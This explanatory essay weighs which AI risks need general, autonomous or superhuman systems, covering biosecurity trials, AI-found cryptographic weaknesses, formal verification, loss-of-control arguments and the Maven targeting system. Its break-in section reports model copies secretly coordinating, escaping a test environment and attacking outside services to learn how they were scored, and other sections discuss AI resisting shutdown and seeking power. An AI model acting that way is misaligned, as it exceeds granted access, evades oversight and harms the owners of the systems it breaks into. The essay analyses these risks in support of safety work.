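Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they explain that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. An attacker can use a new system the afternoon it is released, even though a hospital may take years to start relying on it.

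They argue that the danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These programs are narrow and superhuman, but they became mainly a tool for defence, because people who own software can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can. Attackers had more of an advantage on the early internet, where for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

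Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think restricting access to AI is brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and a cheaper way of training models could suddenly make the restrictions ineffective. Resilience relies on several defences. For example, someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and sellers can check who is buying. These checks work whether or not the attacker used AI.

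Restricting AI lowers the five-step plan's chance of success at the steps where AI helps, and resilience lowers it at the others. The effects multiply, so halving the chance at two different steps cuts the plan's overall chance to a quarter of what it was, which is a reason to do both. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

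The weakness of their proposal is that it depends on competent government. Many agencies and businesses would have to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government isn't known for coordinating well. They are replying to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary restrictions because new abilities can surprise even the developers. It is hard to strengthen defenses at every step in advance without knowing which step the next model will make easy. But restricting one model doesn't solve that problem either if a rival's model has the same ability a few months later.

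### Does it matter who does the harm?

In November 2026, Noah Smith wrote that he had grown increasingly sceptical of the focus in AI safety on whether self-improving AI will set off an intelligence explosion and whether developers should slow down to prevent it. Almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about these two questions.

In his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, he had already said he saw a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses would kill most people within a decade or two. He wrote that whether a nihilist, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI agent released them "might end up being a secondary question".

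Whether an attack comes from a cult using an obedient model or from a group of AI agents would certainly be secondary for the victims. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent the attack, because some precautions work mainly against one of them. Police can infiltrate a cult but not a group of AI agents, while training an AI to have better values does little to stop a cult that is using an obedient model. A laboratory that refuses to make dangerous material for anyone protects against both.

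*AI Biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) opens with Smith's view that AI biosecurity is the most pressing issue facing humanity. Building defences takes years, so he thinks people should prepare for what AI will be able to do when the defences are ready, rather than what it can do now. Experts may predict AI's progress badly. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably take until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but AI solved it within weeks.

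As Smith accepts, progress in biology should be slower, because computers can't check a virus design the way they check a proof. His advice to plan ahead is still sensible, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since ordinary progress could outrun defences that take years to build.

### What do breadth and autonomy add?

Even if narrow tools can do serious harm, generality still matters, because somebody has to choose the tools and fit them together. Suppose five groups have five different plans, and each plan has a 2% chance of success at a different step. A tool that raises the chance at one of those steps to 50% helps only one group, while a general model that can do this for any step makes all five plans 25 times as likely to work. With the general model, nobody needs to know beforehand which step is hard. It might also suggest a different plan that avoids the hard step.

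Autonomy matters most when defenders respond to an attack. A fixed program stops working once they change whatever it relied on, but an agent can detect that its method has failed and try another. People can do this for a program, as they did with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and took years of human planning and intelligence work. But one person can direct only a few operations at a time, whereas thousands of agents can adapt at once.

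Agents could also replace human accomplices. AI Impacts observes that large projects have always needed many willing people, which makes it hard to organise something that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 10% chance of backing out or going to the police. With 20 accomplices, there is a 12% chance that none of them does either. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance rises to 73%.

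A plotter can't necessarily rely on an AI to help in secret. Developers train models to refuse to help with such plots, and a company that runs a model can monitor how people use it. If a plotter replaces 17 human accomplices with a commercial chatbot, the company may be more likely to notice and report the plot than any of those accomplices would have been. This protection disappears if the plotter downloads a model, removes its training to refuse, and runs it privately.

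Governments and companies need accomplices too. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and employees sometimes talk to journalists. Fist and Khan worry that a company could keep its best models to itself and gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or some other narrow field. Companies already use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the same delay would mean a bigger difference in ability if progress sped up. Fist and Khan call this concern speculative, but note that companies have abused great power without AI, as when the United Fruit Company successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala.

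### When could people lose control?

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Transformer concedes that this risk, unlike the others, does depend on AGI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. He concentrates on systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
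- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from having power over people.

AlphaGo plans extremely well, but it models only the Go board, so its plans don't account for the possibility that people could switch it off. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough for a language model to meet the conditions, because it may not be pursuing the plan.

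A system that meets all three could be dangerous because power is useful for almost any objective. If a system has an objective that its developers didn't intend, more computers or money may help it succeed, and being switched off would make it fail, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it.

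Carlsmith says explicitly that the conditions don't require AGI or superintelligence, but they do require some breadth. To foresee what would happen if it tried to prevent a shutdown, a system has to know about computers, companies and how people react to threats. A protein model doesn't have that knowledge, however good it becomes at proteins. Transformer is partly right, because loss of control requires broad understanding, though the system may not have to excel in all the areas it understands.

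The conditions also aren't enough to produce a catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately included systems that might not pose much of a threat on their own. A catastrophe would require developers to build and use such systems despite flaws in the systems' objectives, and the systems' attempts to gain power would have to grow until nearly everyone was permanently disempowered. In 2021, he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%.

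In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger go further and define a category of AI that doesn't require general intelligence. They call AI "prepotent" if using it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if people couldn't stop the change even by unanimous agreement. They suggest that a system could become prepotent by being better at science and engineering than all the world's experts together, by copying itself and consuming resources too fast for people to intervene, or by persuading nations to hand over control.

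Their best example is a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system. Machines can work on Mars, but people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, so most large changes to the Earth would be dangerous to them. A prepotent system could therefore wipe people out as a side effect of such changes.

The example shows that a system could be unstoppable without being generally intelligent, but not that anyone is likely to build one. A virus uses machinery already in its host's cells. Software that copied itself would also have existing computers to run on, but it would still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips. To do without people, it would need mines, factories and robots, and running those takes most of the skills in an economy. Those skills could be spread over many narrow systems, though.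 Critch and Krueger stress that a catastrophe could come from many systems interacting, with no single one responsible.

AI systems without superhuman ability might also do serious harm if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with people's interests, they could hack, earn money and recruit human allies, and together they might overpower everyone else even if none was cleverer than a capable person. Epoch AI gives a lower estimate, that chips shipped through 2027 could run up to 171 million copies of a leading model.

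This is compatible with Carlsmith's first condition, because he allows many smaller systems to count as one. A million agents, each as good as an ordinary hacker, may together outperform the best hackers. To conspire, though, the agents would need a common aim and a way of working together that their owners didn't notice or couldn't stop. Copies of one model may easily have a common aim, since they all have whatever flaws its training left. Until 2026 there was little evidence about whether they would secretly cooperate.

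### The Hugging Face break-in

Fist and Khan describe how, in July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment. They took over a group of OpenAI's own computers and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

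These systems were good enough at hacking, and there were enough of them, to get into computers they had no permission to use. They weren't superhuman at everything, and even the models that companies released that autumn fell short of an employer's standards at ordinary research.

The incident fits Carlsmith's reasoning on a small scale. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and access to other people's computers looked useful for that, so nobody had to give them a desire for power. The incident also weakens the objection to Karnofsky that copies of a model wouldn't coordinate without instructions.

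However, it is weak evidence that AI could take control permanently. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so breaking into computers was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an assistant booking flights. Finding out how a test is scored is also a modest aim. To keep its access for years, an agent would have to stay hidden, pay for computing power and survive repeated attempts to remove it.

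Fist and Khan say that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. The true number may be higher. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that gaps in European reporting rules could leave such events undisclosed. It cites two further examples of this risk: an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

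### Which risks need which abilities?

The table compares the minimum that each risk seems to require. "No" means the harm could happen without the ability, though the ability might still make it worse. Several entries, especially those about permanent loss of control, are judgements that better evidence could change.

| Risk | Breadth | Autonomy | Superhuman level | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
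| AI helps an attacker with the hardest step of a plan | No | No | No, only better than the attacker | Yes |
| AI discovers a weapon that almost anyone could make | No, one science may be enough | No | Probably, in that science | Yes, for someone to use it deliberately |
| A tool makes a nuclear first strike look safe | No | No | Perhaps, at one task such as tracking submarines | Yes, by a government that may think it is defending itself |
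| A system makes mistakes while people trust it or it controls something dangerous | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| A few people carry out a plot that used to need many | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company or government uses AI to dominate others | Helpful but not essential | Helpful but not essential | Not necessarily, if rivals have much weaker AI | Yes |
| Agents break into computers without permission, as in July 2026 | Some | Yes | No, but strong at hacking | No |
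| AI copies itself too fast for people to stop it | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes, at spreading and obtaining resources | No |
| Power-seeking AI permanently escapes human control | Yes, enough to understand people and power | Yes | In some powerful fields, or human level in very large numbers | No |
| One system outwits all of humanity in every field | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practically every field | No |

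## How much danger comes from AI skill in biology and computer security alone?

An AI that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at everything else would still need somebody to do the laboratory work, where mistakes waste time and money. One with the same skill in computer security would need much less help, because attacking a computer is mostly thinking and typing. The same gain in ability should therefore become dangerous sooner in computer security, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this.

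### Design tools and chat models

Biologists use both general chat models and specialised design tools that predict or propose biological molecules. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, slides for a January webinar, Zakaria (2026) describes the design tools as "a different threat surface" from language models.

A design tool could help an expert create something more dangerous than anything in nature, but it would do little for someone who couldn't run a laboratory. An expert may learn nothing new from a chat model, but it could enable more people to attempt an attack. The two effects multiply. If design tools made the worst attack ten times as deadly, and chat models let ten times as many people attempt it, the expected number of deaths would rise a hundredfold.

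In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked with a small American drug-discovery company, reported that their molecule-design software had proposed 40,000 probably toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. They didn't make any. Many of the new molecules might have been impossible to produce or less poisonous than the software predicted, and governments have known how to make deadly chemicals for a century. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a narrow program could suggest dangerous molecules much faster than anyone could test them.

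The most systematic survey of biological tools is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. It found more than 1,000 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It placed 13 of those in the category of greatest concern, and eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The ratings are expert judgements about how a tool might contribute to misuse. Nobody has measured, or is likely to measure, how much any of these tools would help a real attacker.

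RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows up this work and warns that tools for designing proteins or predicting viral mutations could help someone engineer a virus that evades immunity. Vaccine developers want to predict the same mutations, so banning such tools would also remove a defence.

General agents may soon blur the distinction between the two kinds of AI. Most people avoid design tools because they are often awkward to use, but an agent could run one for a user who didn't understand it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, examines the risks of combining agents with these tools in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Harvard's Belfer Center likewise attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, and considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate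 problem.

### Can a chat model teach a beginner laboratory work?

Until recently, most public evidence about how much AI helps people do biology came from written tests, and the few hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks related to producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no technical help.

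The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading chat models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
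| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks, which was the main result. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and this was one of several such comparisons, so it could be luck. But the AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

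Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimate that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in every 1,000 beginners could do a task without AI, about 14 could do it with AI, though the true number might be between 7 and 26.

The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than a moderate one. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help at all.

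Tests on a computer produced a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. Beginners with AI did better than those without it on every benchmark except one that required long answers about virology, where the two groups did about equally well.

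### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Sceptics argue that knowing what to do was never the main obstacle to a biological attack, because an attacker also needs practical skill, materials, and a way to test whether the product works. The gap between the results of the computer tests and the laboratory trial supports their point about practical skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chat model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

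Professional scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

However, some of the trial's results don't fit the sceptics' explanation. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells very hard, because it takes careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants struggled more with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, partly because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

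*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that wrong advice was common, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models can reduce bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of practical skill. If bad advice explains much of the poor result, repeating the trial with models from late 2026 might show considerably more uplift.

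The trial provides little evidence about materials or testing. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies in stock and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so they avoided obstacles that a real beginner would face. On the other hand, a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks and might include a trained biologist. The trial did not measure how much AI would help such a person.

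So the sceptics were probably right about beginners using 2025 models. Their case is weaker for newer models and for people with training, and it hardly applies to design tools, where the worry is mainly about experts. A small uplift could still matter if it came at the step where an attacker would otherwise fail, as in the five-step plan described earlier.

### Defences in biology

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend checks on buyers, which are already common for DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare each order with known dangerous sequences.

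Design tools can weaken this defence by proposing unfamiliar versions of harmful proteins. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft, working with DNA companies and screening specialists, tested several screening programs on computer-generated versions of such proteins, and the programs missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still be harmful. Nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many would have worked. The researchers warned the people responsible for screening before publishing the results, which gave them time to react.

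The update shows that defenders can sometimes respond quickly, since changing software is far easier than developing a vaccine. But screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen orders carefully.

Developers can also restrict who uses the most dangerous design tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managed access, in which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and verify that users have a legitimate purpose. This should be a fairly small burden for new tools, because few people need them, but it doesn't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

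Once an outbreak begins, defenders are at a disadvantage because AI speeds up vaccine design more than testing and manufacture. Defences that work against many diseases avoid some of this delay. For example, cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would help against a new airborne virus. These defences take years to put in place, but governments can start before they know what the threat will be.

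Attackers therefore seem to have more to gain than defenders from a large improvement in biological AI, at least until such protections are in place. Laboratory work currently slows both sides, but defenders have more of it to do because they have to protect millions of people.

### Why codebreaking matters so widely

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. The same few methods protect bank logins, private messages and the controls of power grids. A flaw in one of these methods can endanger everyone whose software relies on it, even if the software contains no mistakes, whereas a flaw in a single program usually endangers only its users. This makes cryptography the clearest example of how skill in one narrow field could have very wide effects.

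Many current cryptographic methods would fail against a sufficiently large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. The American standards agency NIST has therefore been choosing replacements, called post-quantum methods. HAWK was a candidate for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

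Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

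For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 585 years for the old attack and under five minutes for the new one. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but this would have removed much of its advantage over its rivals.

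Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers the discovery encouraging because the review exists to find flaws. His employer, Entrust, sells security products, but his argument is reasonable. Human researchers had already broken other candidates in NIST's competitions, one of them within an hour on a laptop.

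In July, the skill and money needed to find such a flaw fell. With HAWK, AI let someone outside the speciality do work at the level of its leading experts, for a sum that a criminal gang could afford. By contrast, AI barely helped beginners to finish in the biology trial.

The same announcement described an improved attack on AES, the most widely used encryption method, in a weakened form with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, but it still requires an impossible number of encrypted messages, about 2^105, and doesn't break the full version. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct.

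Slow checking holds back defenders more than attackers. Defenders may have to study hundreds of theoretical results to decide which ones matter. Attackers can ignore any result they can't turn into a working program, and they can test a program by running it.

Several models have this ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the five models tested on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 full-strength ones.

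### The lattice results

In November, Anthropic published results with greater possible consequences. They concerned lattices, the basis of several post-quantum standards that organisations have begun to use. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems, such as finding the lattice point closest to a given position, become extremely hard as the number of dimensions grows.

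*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum attack on certain highly structured lattices. The computation it requires grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks, but is enormous even for small problems. The invented figures below show how an attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice.

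| Size of the problem, *n* | Older attack: 2^*n* steps | New attack: *n*^(20 × log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |

The new attack wins easily at the largest size but does far worse at the smallest. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, found a similar pattern for the real attack. Against the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which already need far more than anyone can carry out. These standards get stronger by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so they don't grow in the way that would favour the new attack.

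The panel concluded that the standards remain valid and that organisations should continue adopting them. Ryan (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice cryptography. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards.

But CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten systems in use. It recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and building systems in which a broken method is easy to replace. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for less structured lattices, so the skill that finds weaknesses can also show where there probably aren't any.

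### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

More worryingly, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the American government and are keeping the details secret.

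American security agencies had urged a faster move to post-quantum methods three days earlier. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because neither the agencies nor the companies have said which methods are affected. But both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, after earlier expecting the move to take several years. This suggests they think the problem is more than theoretical, since companies rarely do that much work early otherwise.

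Secrecy gives defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory could find them too, and it might not tell anyone. Replacing the cryptography in a hospital's old equipment can take years. New cryptography also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and is waiting to decrypt.

Defenders do have an advantage here that they lack in biology, because the replacement already exists and can be copied onto a billion devices at little cost. If they finish switching to it before attackers rediscover the weaknesses, AI will have made the internet safer. Until then, attackers gain more than defenders, because they need to find only one important system that its owner hasn't updated.

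The cryptography results show that an AI strong in one field can threaten serious harm without being superhuman at everything. But they don't show that a system designed to be narrow could have done the same, because Claude, which produced them, is a general model. To attack HAWK, it read the existing research, wrote programs, ran experiments and used several agents that exchanged messages. A rule against general models might have prevented this work, which a rule against superintelligence would have allowed.

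### Can defenders prove that software is safe?

Most cyberattacks exploit mistakes in software rather than break the mathematics of cryptography. AI is good at finding these mistakes, and its level of skill may determine whether this helps attackers or defenders more.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its owner and an attacker use equally good AI models. Each has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, and the owner fixes every flaw he finds. On average the attacker is left with

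100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

flaws to exploit.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As AI improves, the program first becomes more dangerous and then becomes safer. But if the owner never installs fixes, an attacker with the 90% model can choose from 90 flaws. The real balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on maintenance as well as intelligence, and small organisations may do much worse than large technology companies. In one respect, the calculation probably overstates how many flaws are left for attackers, because similar models will tend to find the same ones.

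Defenders can prove that software has no flaws of certain kinds. Programmers usually test software by running it on many inputs, which can miss the one that causes trouble. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every permitted input. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are code that other programs build on. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the work, explains that the model turned existing tests into precise statements and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory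 error. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, too many for people to read, but a computer could check them. The model also found and fixed hundreds of mistakes that earlier testing had missed.

This is a real gain for defence, because better AI can't find a way around a correct proof. Attackers have to look for something the proof doesn't cover, and there is still plenty of that. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof establishes only that a model of the program meets its specification, the statement of what the program should do. A banking program can pass every proof and still show customers each other's accounts if nobody specified that it mustn't. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

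The 123 proofs also cover test programs built from the libraries and compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few ordinary laptops use. Developers would need to extend the work to other chips and to whole applications. Even then, the proofs wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Paoletto cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

In the long run, computer security probably favours defenders more than biology does, because defenders can test their own systems first, prove some of them safe and distribute a repair in hours. The next few years look worse for defenders, because attackers can use new models immediately, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, while much of the world's software has not been proven safe and some of it no longer has a maintainer.

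## What happens when limited systems control weapons, markets and public services?

The AI systems that armies, traders and welfare offices use can be dangerous even when they work badly, because people have given them authority over something important. A spam filter's mistake loses somebody an email, but if an equally unreliable program decided whose bank account to freeze, its mistakes would leave people unable to buy food. This differs from the danger of an AI that can break codes, which comes from its skill.

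### How does authority magnify mistakes?

The expected harm from such a system is roughly

harm = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of mistakes that somebody catches in time, and *h* the average harm from an uncaught mistake.

Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide 20 cases a day and get 2% of them wrong, and colleagues or applicants catch half of the mistakes. That leaves 200 bad decisions a day. If a program takes over all 20,000 cases and gets only 1% wrong, but works so fast that people catch only a tenth of its mistakes, 180 bad decisions remain. That is only 10% fewer, even though the error rate has halved. The program's mistakes may also be more concentrated than those of the clerks, who have different blind spots. If the program misreads one kind of document, it will wrong everyone who submits it.

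A more intelligent system would make fewer mistakes, but people might let it make more decisions and check them less. Whether greater intelligence reduces the harm depends on which effect is larger.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the software that the project produced with the data company Palantir. The software combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Narrow computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them. The user can then order a strike and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

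Maven also includes a general language model, Anthropic's Claude, which answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns in what the vision models detect. An anonymous official quoted in a book about the project said such models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. So Maven combines narrow and general AI, though its vision models had transformed targeting before Claude was added.

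The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. On the same day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles and 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death counts range from 156 to more than 170.

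It is less certain how the school became a target, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation. According to its description of the site, which Chennamkulath (2026) summarises in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the land had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

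According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

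The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts.

Others think AI had little to do with it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources hold the view stated in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

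The Pentagon's inquiry might settle much of this, but its findings were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Lawmakers said the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since, according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to update a record, and software that may have worked as designed helped turn that record into a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports a similar analysis, which attributes the error to old data combined with a faster process, not to the language model.

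A more intelligent system might have prevented the strike. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, which is tedious for people but fairly easy for a good vision model. But if CNN's sources are right, a hurried officer might have ignored a better model's warning too.

### Does faster targeting have to be less careful?

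CSIS argues Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, they can think for longer about each target.

Armies can also use the time they save to attack more targets, and a commander in the first hours of a war has strong reasons to do so. Suppose one target in 200 is a mistake. An army that hits 100 targets a day makes a mistake every other day, while one that hits 1,000 makes five a day. Its error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The real staffing in Iran may have been very different, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War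 on Iran* raises the same concern, that speed leaves too little time for review.

Hitting more targets also had diminishing returns. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and that by July the American commander was telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Yet the war was still going on in late November. Maven had made one step of the war much faster, but the bottleneck was elsewhere. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

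### Weapons that choose their own targets

Maven recommends targets to people, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human decision. For decades, navies have had weapons that can operate this way, including the American Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react.

Even simple automated weapons can kill the wrong people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its operators could have overruled the computer, but they had very little time and believed they were under attack, so they fired and killed both airmen.

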